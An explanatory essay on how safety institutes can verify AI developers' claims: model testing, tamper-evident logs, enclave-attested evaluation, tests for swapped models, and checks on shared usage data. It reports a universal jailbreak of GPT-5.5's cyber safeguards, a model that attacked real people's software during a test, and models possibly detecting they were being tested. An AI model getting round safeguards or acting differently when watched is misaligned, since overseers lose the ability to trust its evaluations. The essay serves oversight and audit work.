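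In spring 2026 UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's system card, the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards on many different requests. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in longer sessions where the model acted as an agent.

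OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. UK AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked, because the version OpenAI provided had a "configuration issue".

OpenAI doesn't explain what the issue was, but GPT-5.5's safeguards have several parts that someone could set wrongly. The company trains the model to refuse some requests. A fast filter then picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second monitoring model reads those and blocks dangerous answers. OpenAI can also restrict or ban suspicious accounts, and it applies looser rules to security professionals whose identity it has checked. If the second monitor was off in the test version, an attack might succeed there but fail against the public product, and the reverse might happen if the test version was stricter. The institute could learn little about the fix from either result.

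OpenAI also reported that the final launch version blocked every confirmed, high-severity attack from separate campaigns by outside testers. This suggests the changes helped, but it is OpenAI's own account, which describes those campaigns separately from UK AISI's test. The evidence would have been much more convincing if UK AISI had tried its six-hour attack again on the final version and failed.

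OpenAI could truthfully say that it had shared the model before release, that a government institute had found a serious flaw, and that it had acted on the finding. It deserves credit for this and for publishing a detail that makes its launch look less tidy. But this doesn't establish that the fix worked. To check that, the institute needed the right version early enough to notice a fault, get a corrected copy and run the attack again.

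This is hard to arrange because companies keep adjusting safeguards until launch. An investigator would also need records from both organizations to find out exactly what went wrong. UK AISI should have the logs of its attack and of the attempted check, and OpenAI has the settings of the test version and the product.

The same institute had fewer problems measuring GPT-5.5's abilities. It tested the launch checkpoint and the version with fewer refusals, and the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Access good enough to measure what a model can do may be useless for checking a safeguard, because the safeguard depends on everything the company has built around the model.

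### What becomes public

After a test, the institute and the company decide what to publish, and they may publish nothing. In November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and UK AISI released *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an early example of how much can be published. They named the model and the three others they had compared it with, said that Anthropic had received the findings before releasing the model on 22 October, and reported each institute's results separately. For example, the US testers set 40 public cybersecurity challenges. The model solved 32.5% of them, and the best of the other models solved 35%.

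The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) is more than 40 pages long and includes the instructions for an automated grader. UK AISI withheld its biology results, and neither institute said how many days it had access to the model. An outsider could still compare the published results with Anthropic's own statements or rerun the public challenges.

UK AISI still publishes reports on some models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Mythos 5.2. The best-known figure for CAISI is only a total, NIST's May 2026 count of "more than 40" evaluations. That is about two a month if the count began with the first agreements in August 2024. The total is good evidence that CAISI had a working programme and that companies were supplying models.

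The number is hard to interpret further because NIST didn't say what counts as one evaluation. OpenAI gave CAISI a launch version of GPT-5.5 and one with fewer refusals, and CAISI tested biology and hacking. That could count as one evaluation, two if each subject counts separately, or four if each version does too. Readers also can't tell how deep the tests went. By UK AISI's early standards, an evaluation might mean a few days of automated questions or several weeks of expert work.

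The word "such" is also a problem, because the sentence before it mentions both tests of models before release and assessments afterward, and the total may include both. CAISI needs no special access to test a product that is already on sale, so the figure doesn't establish that companies supplied models early 40 times.

NIST left out the models' names and the test results, including whether any test led a company to change or delay a model. Some of the results may be classified, and naming an unreleased model could reveal a company's plans. Once the model is released, naming it no longer reveals those plans, so CAISI could then publish one line for each test with the model's name, the dates of access and the subjects tested.

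## Showing that the tested model is the released one and that the record is complete

Cryptographic and statistical tools can reduce how much an institute has to trust a model's version name. Most are cheap and some are decades old, but each proves less than people tend to assume.

### Fingerprints of model files

A model is a set of very large files that mostly contain weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a fingerprint of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one number in the file gives a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to build two files with the same fingerprint, or to reconstruct a file from its fingerprint. So Halden can give an institute its model's fingerprint without revealing the model, and it can't later claim that it meant a different file.

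Matching fingerprints prove that two files are identical, provided that somebody computed both from the real files. They don't show which file a server is using to answer questions. If the fingerprints differ, they don't show how much the files differ. Companies often store a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run, and that routine step changes the fingerprint as thoroughly as retraining the model on cyberattacks would.

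The weights are also only part of a product, and a wrong setting elsewhere can spoil a test. This happened when UK AISI received a misconfigured version of GPT-5.5. A fingerprint of the weights alone would probably not reveal such an error, so Halden should fingerprint a full list of the weights, the standing instructions the product gives the model, the filters and the settings.

### Signed receipts and numbered logs

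To make a receipt for a handover, the institute computes the fingerprint of what it received, adds the date, the sender and a short description, and signs the result with its private digital key. Anyone with the institute's public key can confirm that the institute signed exactly that text. A receipt listing ten results would settle the dispute if Halden later said it had sent twelve.

A dated fingerprint of a file proves only that the institute had that file on that date. The contents may still be false or incomplete. An institute that accesses a model remotely never has the weights, so it can only record whatever fingerprint the developer gives it.

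A numbered log records the receipts in order. Each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so if someone alters entry 7, its fingerprint no longer matches the one recorded in entry 8. The log's keeper could still rewrite everything from entry 7 onwards, so the keeper has to publish the latest fingerprint regularly, somewhere the keeper can't retract it. Outsiders can then detect whether any earlier entry has been deleted or altered. They should also compare the fingerprints they have received, because a dishonest keeper could show one log to the institute and another to the public.

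The entries can stay secret, since the public needs only their fingerprints. But someone could guess a short entry, such as Halden's "2 of 12 succeeded", compute its fingerprint and check whether it matches the published one. Adding a long random number to each entry prevents this.

### Attested evaluation

Secure hardware can connect a file to the server that is answering questions, which receipts and logs can't do. Some processors can run a program inside an enclave, a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read or alter with ordinary software. The processor then signs a report, called an attestation, with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the report contains a fingerprint of the program that started in the enclave and a random number that the checker has just supplied, which stops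 anyone from passing off an old report as new.

For an attestation to cover the model as well, the program has to fingerprint the weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the program does this once at startup and includes the fingerprint in every later attestation. An institute that knows the right fingerprint can then tie each answer to one exact model.

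Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an evaluation on this idea. The developer sends its encrypted model into an enclave, and the tester sends in encrypted test code and questions, so neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the result to fingerprints of the model, code and questions, which goes into a public log. After release, the product also runs in an enclave, which fingerprints the model it has loaded and stops if the fingerprint doesn't match the one in the log. Each answer then comes with proof that the model that produced it got a particular test score.

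The design also covers less precise copies of the model, which take less computing power to run. An enclave makes the copy and signs a statement linking its fingerprint to the original's. This proves where the copy came from, though the copy may behave a little differently from the original.

An attestation can't show that the test was any good, or that the developer didn't run others. It is also only as reliable as the hardware. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system but excludes from its scope physical tampering and side channels, which leak secrets through clues such as timing. This matters because the developer, or a cloud company it pays, houses the machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded government. A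 company hiding a bad result would usually have fewer resources than such a government, but much easier access to the machine.

### One model from commitment to release

Suppose Halden plans to release a model on 1 April and agrees to use all of these tools.

| Step | What it establishes | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March: Halden sends the institute a signed fingerprint of its full list of files | Halden can't swap a file later without changing the fingerprint | That these are the files Halden means to release |
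| 2–22 March: the institute tests the model and saves several thousand ordinary answers | How the connected model behaves | That the connected model has the stated fingerprint, unless an enclave attests to it |
| 23 March: the institute signs a receipt with the model's fingerprint, the dates of access and a fingerprint of the results, and Halden countersigns | Both sides agree on what happened | That they both recorded it honestly |
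| 24 March: the institute publishes the receipt's fingerprint in a public log | The receipt existed by that date, and later changes will show | That the institute will produce the receipt when someone needs it |
| 1 April: Halden releases the model, and the institute compares the fingerprint of the running files with the receipt | The tested and released files are identical | The hardware maker, or an inspector who computed the fingerprint on site; and that all customers get the same servers |
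| After 1 April: the institute asks the public product ordinary questions and compares the answers with the saved ones | The product's behaviour hasn't changed much | That Halden can't recognize the institute's questions and treat them differently |

Halden and an institute could carry out every step that precedes the release date with free software and no enclave, but the institute would then have to trust Halden about which model it had tested.

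Suppose the institute finds a flaw and Halden retrains the model on 26 March to fix it. The fingerprints won't match on 1 April, even though everyone wanted the fix. The institute needs to test the new version, or at least the repair, and log a second receipt. A mismatch is a reason to ask questions, but if the agreement treated it as a violation, Halden would have a reason not to make late fixes.

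CAISI often tests versions with fewer refusals. If Halden made such a version by further training, it will also have its own fingerprint. A fingerprint can't show that two different files share an origin, but an enclave can attest to the training that turned one into the other. In tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues, attesting to this kind of training added at most about 2% to the training time.

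### How many questions will catch a change

If the released product doesn't run in an enclave and nobody can inspect the servers, the institute can only compare the product's answers with those of the tested model. In the simplest case, a model always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose a changed model would answer a share *p* of questions differently, and the institute picks its questions at random.

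One question misses the change with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* questions all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of catching the change, the institute needs

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which means *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

The top of that fraction is about −3 and, when *p* is small, the bottom is about −*p*, so the institute needs about 3/*p* questions. That is 60 questions if the changed model answers 5% of questions differently, and 300 if it answers 1% differently. If the answers to 60 questions all match, the institute can say with 95% confidence that the model has changed on fewer than about 5% of such questions.

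The number of questions an institute needs depends on what it asks about. If Halden changed only what the model says about attacking power grids, the change might affect one in 10,000 answers to ordinary questions, and the institute would need to ask 30,000 of them. The change might affect half of the answers to questions about power grids, so five of those would be enough. An institute should therefore choose many of its questions from the areas it is worried about.

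The rule also assumes that the institute has the original model's answers to the same questions, that each question is an independent draw, and that Halden can't spot the questions and send them to the original model. The rule can easily be adapted to cases where Halden sends only some of its traffic to a different model. If one request in ten goes to a model that disagrees with the original half the time, *p* is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, and the institute again needs 60 questions.

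### When the same model gives different answers

In practice, the same model can answer the same prompt differently, because most products choose each word partly at random. Even without this randomness, the underlying probabilities shift slightly depending on the other requests the server is handling, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains. One changed answer therefore doesn't prove that the model is different, and the institute has to compare patterns across many answers.

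*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to test whether two interfaces serve the same model. The auditor asks both interfaces the same questions several times and counts how many characters match, position by position, in each pair of answers to a question. If both interfaces serve the same model, answers from different interfaces should match about as well as answers from the same one. The score is the average match among the first interface's answers, plus the average among the second's, minus twice the average between the two.

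Suppose answers match in 20 places within each set but only 14 across them. The score is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12, whereas identical models would score close to zero. To check whether a score of 12 could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random sets, recomputes the score and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles score 12 or more, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

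The test's power is its chance of catching a real difference. For changes such as storing the weights less precisely or adding a hidden watermark to the text, its median power was 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. This took about 250 answers from each interface, roughly ten to each of 25 questions. Power was much lower when the loss of precision was slight. The test always detected the replacement of one model with another, except between some pairs of Meta's Llama models, where its power fell to about 75%. That lower figure is more relevant here because Halden's final version will resemble the tested version at least as closely as one Llama model resembles another.

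Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that were inconsistent with the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Halden doesn't publish its weights, but later answers can also be compared with earlier ones, so the institute should save some during its tests. These should come from the planned release version, not one with its safeguards removed.

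Catching a company that swaps models on only some requests is harder. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed a test that handles this better, but *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that both it and a version of Gao and colleagues' test failed completely when a tenth of 200 short answers came from a substitute model. Honest companies also run the same model with different settings, and once the researchers had adjusted the older tests to tolerate those differences, the tests no longer detected the substitute.

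The new test in *API-TAIL* uses the claimed model's own weights to calculate how surprising each answer is, then counts the answers that stand out. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest services. With the main substitutes again answering one request in ten, its power ranged from 33% to 100% with 200 requests. With 400, the 33% rose to 62%. But even with 400 requests, under the settings an ordinary user would have, the test never detected the previous release of the same model running on its developer's own platform. That substitution is uncomfortably close to Halden's case. An institute without the weights could use this test only if Halden let it run the test inside an enclave.

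If the institute only wants to know whether something has changed, it can find out cheaply. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities of possible first words in each reply. They found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, supplied the probabilities it needs.

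*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. After a tiny change to the weights, the model starts giving the same word every time. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Daily checks of 53 services over 23 days found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a company's public notice that it had replaced a model. The method fails if a service hides the model's reasoning, because the first words are then hidden too.

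An institute that uses any of these tests regularly has to plan for false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a daily test would wrongly flag an unchanged model about 18 times a year. It makes sense to confirm each alarm with a new, larger sample before asking the developer to explain it.

### Tests that never reach the log

All of these tools work on things that someone has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats ruling out undeclared activity as a separate task from checking declared activity. Its technical proposals for ruling it out involve accounting for everything that known data centres do and searching for hidden ones. These proposals were designed for projects that use thousands of chips for months, whereas Halden's two missing tests might have taken one afternoon on a handful of chips.

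A fingerprint can't reveal a test that was never logged, because there is no record to compute it from. If Halden logs only ten of twelve tests, every entry will still match the next and every signature will be valid.

The best remedy is to have Halden register its tests before it knows the results. The institute numbers each planned test, and Halden records the number, the planned date, and the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. Afterwards, every number needs either a result or a written reason for cancelling. The institute can then see which tests are missing and judge Halden's reasons. If Halden switched to easier questions, their fingerprint would be different. The register also needs a closing entry with the total number of tests, since otherwise Halden could drop the last two without leaving a gap.

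Halden could still try each test in private and register only those that turn out well. This matters less for tests that the agreement requires, because Halden must still run them officially and a bad private result will probably recur. Registration is a much weaker check on tests that Halden invents itself, which may be the most informative, since its staff know the model best.

Logging every test would also be a burden. Developers run huge numbers of informal tests while training a model, and few would agree to record them all. A workable rule might cover only tests of serious risks on versions the company is considering for release. For other tests, the evidence has to come from people who know what happened or from auditors who can see the company's internal records. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews closer to ready than the chip-based methods,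 which they expect people to be able to get round until there is much more research.

### Prototypes and pilots

Fingerprints, signatures and logs are everyday technology. Attested evaluation is newer, and its cost depends heavily on the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues tested a small Llama model in Amazon enclaves that had no graphics chips (GPUs), the processors that normally run AI. Processing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) cost $5.80 in an enclave, $2.61 on a similar machine without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU and more than 100 times slower. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with the machine that had no enclave.) The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave, where it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the GPU. They expected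 a system with secure GPUs to cost as little as five times the normal price.

Secure GPUs have since made this look much more practical. On an NVIDIA H100, Chantasantitam and colleagues found that fingerprinting and signing added between 0.1% and about 11% to the time of an evaluation. The baseline was the same machine already in secure mode, so these figures exclude the time added by secure mode itself. The models they tested had at most 8 billion parameters and fitted on one GPU, whereas the largest models need many.

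Institutes began trying this in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a pilot in which the non-profit OpenMined worked with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. As harmless stand-ins, they used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. Both sides reviewed and signed the code before it ran, and a shared log recorded every action. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. The computers needed only 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing what to run. A real evaluation would presumably take far longer to approve, with lawyers and security teams involved.

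The first pilot with real secrets came in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test a Gemini model without seeing its weights and without showing Google their questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was small and by then fairly old. The testers were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing. Google couldn't see the model's answers either, so it could not tune a later model to the test.

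The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the testers relied partly on security supplied by the company they were testing. The aim was also to keep secrets. To prove that a tested model is the released one, someone would still have to compare the fingerprint from the enclave with that of the product customers use.

CAISI is at an earlier stage. NIST's *Announcement* (2026), dated 27 March, says that the centre signed a research agreement with OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data, models or test questions confidential. The two organisations plan to use PySyft, the OpenMined software used in both pilots. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards and best practices, including ways to measure how much AI improves workers' productivity. The announcement doesn't name a developer, a model or a date for a first test.

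## Checking shared usage data

Usage records stay on the developer's servers, so a government that receives a usage figure depends on the developer for the underlying conversations, the counting and the definitions of what is counted.

Governments want usage data because they need to know which industries are adopting AI, how it is changing people's work and how people misuse it. These concerns came up in Australia's talks with Anthropic. The ministers' briefing for the signing on 1 April, released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), included Dario Amodei's warning that AI could displace up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) sets out officials' agenda for a technical safety meeting with the company, including how Anthropic monitors its products after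 release and how it would report a crisis affecting public safety.

### How the Anthropic Economic Index works

Anthropic launched its Economic Index in February 2025, when only AI providers could directly see what people did with their tools, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). The latest edition dates from June 2026, and in mid-November Anthropic's page for the index still listed 26 June as its last update.

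Anthropic (2026) samples conversations every day, which allows it to track usage by the hour. Each earlier edition used a sample from a single week. Claude reads the sampled conversations and answers set questions about each one, such as whether it was for work, study or personal use. A question added in June covers what Claude produced, with more than 30 possible answers, such as a recipe or an email. Claude found such a product in 93% of conversations. Claude also matches conversations to tasks in O\*NET, an American catalogue of the tasks in each occupation.

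A privacy filter then drops groups that are too small. In the index's third edition, the minimum was 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a US state, according to documentation copied on the data site Baselight. The label "not_classified" covered both data the filter had removed and data Claude couldn't classify.

Anthropic publishes the remaining totals by month, with separate figures for chat and Cowork (a version of Claude for longer tasks) and for the API, which other companies' software uses to connect to Claude. Outsiders can download the totals and redo Anthropic's calculations, but they can't check the totals because that would require access to the conversations.

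### From a conversation to a government figure

If a grain farmer in Queensland asks Claude to compare two quotes for an irrigation pump, the conversation can count in a figure about Australian agriculture only if the farmer is using a product that Anthropic samples. The national figures in Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026) describe consumer use of the Claude.ai website and apps in February. They exclude farmers who reach Claude through an agricultural company's software, and the index doesn't cover ChatGPT at all. The June edition covers the API, but only traffic that goes directly to Anthropic, so it misses customers who connect through another company's cloud.

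These gaps affect financial services, one of the four sectors the MOU singles out. The ministers' briefing listed Commonwealth Bank among the organisations Anthropic works with. If the bank's staff use Claude under a business contract, a consumer sample probably misses them.

The June edition also included a survey on how AI is affecting people's work. Anthropic invited only people whose personal accounts were at least two weeks old, then excluded anyone with fewer than five recent sessions. That left about 9,700 people, 12% of them women.

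Next, Claude has to label the farmer's conversation correctly. It could reasonably choose a farm manager's task or a purchasing clerk's. The bigger difficulty is that O\*NET sorts tasks by occupation, whereas the MOU's sectors are industries. An accountant's conversations count as accounting even if she works for a mining company, which belongs to the natural resources sector. People's tasks can also differ widely from their jobs. In the June survey, managers made up 23% of the respondents, but only 4% of Claude sessions were management tasks.

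Estimates for small categories are also very sensitive to classification errors. Suppose 0.5% of Australian conversations concern farming. If Claude finds all of them but also labels 1% of the other conversations as farming, the index will put farming at about 1.5%, three times the true figure, even though Claude classified about 99% of conversations correctly.

Some mistakes tend to exaggerate problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers that if they ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong. Claude's summaries of groups of conversations also sometimes "assume the worst", partly because its instructions slightly favour summaries that clearly describe harmful behaviour. A government that uses such summaries to measure misuse could easily overestimate it.

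The privacy filter may then remove the farmer's conversations. Australia accounted for 1.6% of the million conversations in the February sample, or about 16,000. If 0.5% of those concerned farming, that would be 80 conversations. If they were spread evenly over 20 tasks, each task would have four, and a filter that drops small groups could delete them all. Filtering has probably already removed some Australian tasks. Anthropic's Australian data contains 171 distinct tasks, compared with 3,258 in its worldwide data, and 16,000 conversations must have involved more than 171. The company published no breakdown for any of the MOU's four sectors.

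It published figures for each state and territory, some based on very few conversations. The Northern Territory's share was 0.1% of the Australian total, or roughly 16 conversations. A few more or fewer would noticeably change how much the territory appears to use AI.

Even an accurate figure can mislead someone who compares it with an older one. On 10 March 2026, Anthropic announced that Australia ranked fourth in the world for use of Claude.ai relative to population. Three weeks later, the February sample put it seventh, with 4.1 times the use that its working-age population would predict. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reported that by July it was first, with more than six times the predicted use. The rise may reflect rapid growth in use, but Anthropic also changed its sampling between the last two figures, and a change of method can move a country's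 rank without anyone using Claude more.

The dates of a sample can have a similar effect. On 14 April, just before the American filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A government should ask the company to run the old and new methods on the same month before treating a difference between two editions as a trend.

### What Australia has received

Anthropic promised to share Economic Index data with Australia when it signed the MOU, but neither side appears to have published a record of any delivery. The public therefore can't tell whether Australia has received anything beyond the data anyone can download.

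Officials were using the index. Treasury (2026) released a briefing for the treasurer, dated 30 March, that ranked Australia seventh of 116 countries, with a usage score of 4.11. Those numbers match the ones Anthropic published and predate the signing, so they aren't evidence that Anthropic shared data privately. The government's announcement, *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* (Ayres and Charlton, 2026), didn't mention index data.

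About three weeks after the signing, Anthropic made a submission to a parliamentary inquiry into productivity, in which it offered to share internal data with the government. Capital Brief's *Anthropic weighs in on Australian productivity debate* describes the submission as the only one from an AI platform. The offer suggests that the company was willing to share more than it had released publicly, but it doesn't show that any data was shared.

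The industry department's papers contain some hints about what was planned. Officials expected the MOU to work like a "head agreement", under which departments might negotiate more detailed arrangements with Anthropic. In the papers it released, the department blacked out the contents of a document titled "Engagement Architecture" and a passage headed "Next steps for collaboration". On 13 March, the day after a meeting with Anthropic, a senior official circulated an updated MOU and a "Confidentiality Deed" for discussion. If the parties signed that deed, it might explain why neither has said much. But the papers about the deal predate the signing of the MOU, so they couldn't record a delivery made under it.

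A dated email or covering letter listing the files would settle the matter. Someone could request documents from after 1 April under freedom-of-information law, or a senator could put a written question to the department. Even a refusal might reveal that a document exists, as happened when the department withheld everything in "Engagement Architecture" except the title.

If files turn up, the next step is to compare them with the public data for the same period. Files that contain only public numbers would be convenient for officials, but figures for business customers or the mining industry would be new information. Government research may also show whether officials received unpublished data. Grattan (2026), in *Can AI fix Australia's productivity flatline?*, reported on a Treasury paper that found AI had so far had limited effects on the labour market. If a paper like that cited Claude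 figures that Anthropic had never published, readers would know that the government had received more than the public.

### Checks that a recipient can make

Suppose Halden, an invented developer, tells Australia's institute that 6% of its Australian conversations last quarter concerned health, up from 4%. The institute should first ask how Halden got the number: which products and customers it sampled, on what dates, what exact instructions it gave the classifier, how much data the privacy filter removed, and what has changed since the previous quarter. The answers alone may explain the increase, for example if Halden added a fitness app to the sample in July.

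The institute can also test the classifier without seeing any private conversations. WildChat is a public collection of conversations with AI models, and Anthropic has used it to let outside researchers try their questions before a study. The institute's staff could label several hundred WildChat conversations by hand, ask Halden to run its classifier on the same ones, and compare the results. A classifier that does well on WildChat may still do badly on business documents, because public collections contain more casual use.

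Official business surveys are a useful comparison because they don't depend on the developer. A survey usually counts firms that use AI, whereas Halden counts conversations, so the two percentages shouldn't match, but they should broadly agree about which industries use AI most and where use is growing. If a survey found that hospitals had rapidly adopted AI and Halden's data showed no change, Halden might be leaving out its hospital customers, or the hospitals might be using another company's product. Independent projects such as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which tracks AI's economic impact, can help in the same way.

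Data from a second developer would help tell these explanations apart. The two companies may define "health" differently, so the institute should ask both to label the same WildChat conversations. If one finds that 5% concern health and the other 9%, the institute can estimate how much of the gap between their usage figures comes from definitions.

The most thorough check is an inspection inside Halden's systems. An inspector draws records at random from the quarter's sample and checks whether each label is right. The 3/*p* rule for detecting a changed model also applies here. If 300 random records contain no errors, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. To lower that bound to 0.1%, she would need 3,000 records with no errors.

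As the farming example showed, an error rate of 1% can triple the reported size of a small category. An inspector checking the figure for farming should therefore draw a separate sample from the records labelled "farming". If two-thirds of the sample is about something else, the published figure may be three times too high. She should also sample the remaining records, in case the classifier has missed some that are about farming.

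However many records she checks, she can't draw conclusions about records outside the pool she sampled. If Halden had left out all its business customers, the 300 consumer records could be accurate and the national figure still badly wrong. To find such a gap, she needs a count from another part of the company, such as billing records or server logs. If the logs show 70 million Australian conversations and the sample came from a pool of 40 million, she can ask about the other 30 million.

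### Objections from privacy and trade secrets

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and they haven't agreed to let a government inspector read any of it. Anthropic says its own employees don't see the underlying conversations when they use Anthropic Insights, its tool for studying usage. An inspector who read 300 real conversations would have more access than the company's researchers.

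This is a good reason not to hand over conversations, but the inspector has other ways to check the labels. She could use conversations from people who have agreed to share theirs. She could also write several hundred herself, have Halden mix them into the pool, and see how the classifier labels them, although invented conversations may be tidier than real ones. An enclave, the sealed hardware that institutes have tried for model tests, could run an agreed classifier and sign the totals. The signature would prove which program ran and on which dataset, but Halden would still have chosen the dataset.

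Totals can expose people as well. In Anthropic's example, a table of 100 conversations shows 70% with "low" frustration and 29% with "medium", so anyone can work out that the one hidden conversation was "high". Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack a set of results from Insights, and gave them two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit. They couldn't identify any user, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

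After that test, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group. A higher minimum protects people, but it would remove more of the data about small countries and industries, which is what Australia asked about. Pooling a full year of conversations, or combining all farming tasks into one total, would keep more groups above the minimum.

Companies also have commercial reasons to be cautious about sharing usage data. Exact counts would reveal how fast a product is growing, and a breakdown of business customers could reveal who they are. In its June report, Anthropic gave the amount of text that Claude processes only relative to an average or median, not as a total. But statistics agencies already collect confidential figures from businesses and publish only totals for whole industries, and an institute could do the same. Companies have much less commercial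 reason to withhold their methods, since a list of the products missing from a sample, for example, would tell a competitor very little.

### Proposals for regular sharing

Britain's memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention usage data, but neither specifies a dataset or a schedule. The best-documented arrangement so far is between Anthropic and three research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

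In that pilot, which began in February 2026, the researchers wrote their own questions and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations for each research group. Before handing over the results, Anthropic's staff redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters of conversations, which accounted for roughly 3% to 4.3% of the conversations, and gave a brief reason each time. They also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they suspected its wording had produced misleading summaries. Anthropic could review the write-ups for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people misuse Claude. Otherwise the researchers could publish what they liked, and Anthropic published online the exact data they had received.

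A government could ask for the same terms, and it would then know the sample size and how much the company had removed. But it would need wider coverage. The pilot left out business and API customers, and its coding data came only from consumers who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic also redacted descriptions of how users had got round its safeguards, which is sensible in a public dataset. A safety institute would want those descriptions more than almost anything else, so it would need to receive them confidentially.

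Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) argues that more usage data should reach researchers, policymakers and the public, and invites researchers to register their interest in future studies. Anthropic could similarly send governments data every quarter, answering the same questions each time, listing the products and customers left out, and including a month of data from both the old and new methods whenever the method changes. It could answer some of Australia's questions without a classifier, because it presumably knows which of its business customers are banks or mining companies and could add up their use of Claude from account records without anyone reading a conversation.

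## Comparing company reports with institute reports

Developers often describe tests by outsiders in a new model's system card, and UK AISI publishes some of its own results. When both describe the same test, a reader can compare the two accounts without access to the institute's files or the company's servers.

To compare the two accounts, the reader searches the company's model card for the institute's name and notes who tested the model, which version they used, when and for how long, whether its safeguards were on, and what they found. The reader then looks for the institute's own account and notes the same details. Skimming titles isn't enough. In early 2026, for example, UK AISI tested seven models on simulated networks for a single post whose title named none of them.

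### Four possible results

| Who reports the test | What a reader can conclude | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Company and institute | The test happened, and details in both accounts are probably right | One account may only repeat the other |
| Company only | The company has made a claim that the institute could contradict | The company may have left findings out or described them too kindly |
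| Institute only | The test happened | The institute may have used a public model, so the company may have shared nothing |
| Neither | Nothing | A secret test looks the same as no test |

Reports from a company and an institute are much stronger evidence when each did its own analysis. In October 2026, UK AISI (2026) published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked real people's software during a test in July, and noted that Anthropic had done a separate analysis. Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. The cause might have been better training, or the newer models might have detected that they were being tested. Someone who read only one analysis could have taken its explanation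 as settled. The 2025 posts about security work with OpenAI and Anthropic are weaker evidence, because the institutes mostly referred readers to the companies' own accounts.

An institute's report doesn't always mean that a company shared something. In July 2026, UK AISI published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download these open models, so the institute didn't need their developers' help.

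### Claude Opus 5: findings quoted by the company

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, is a good example of what a company can share. Anthropic gave UK AISI an earlier snapshot of the model, let the institute choose its own cyber tests, and reproduced the institute's findings word for word.

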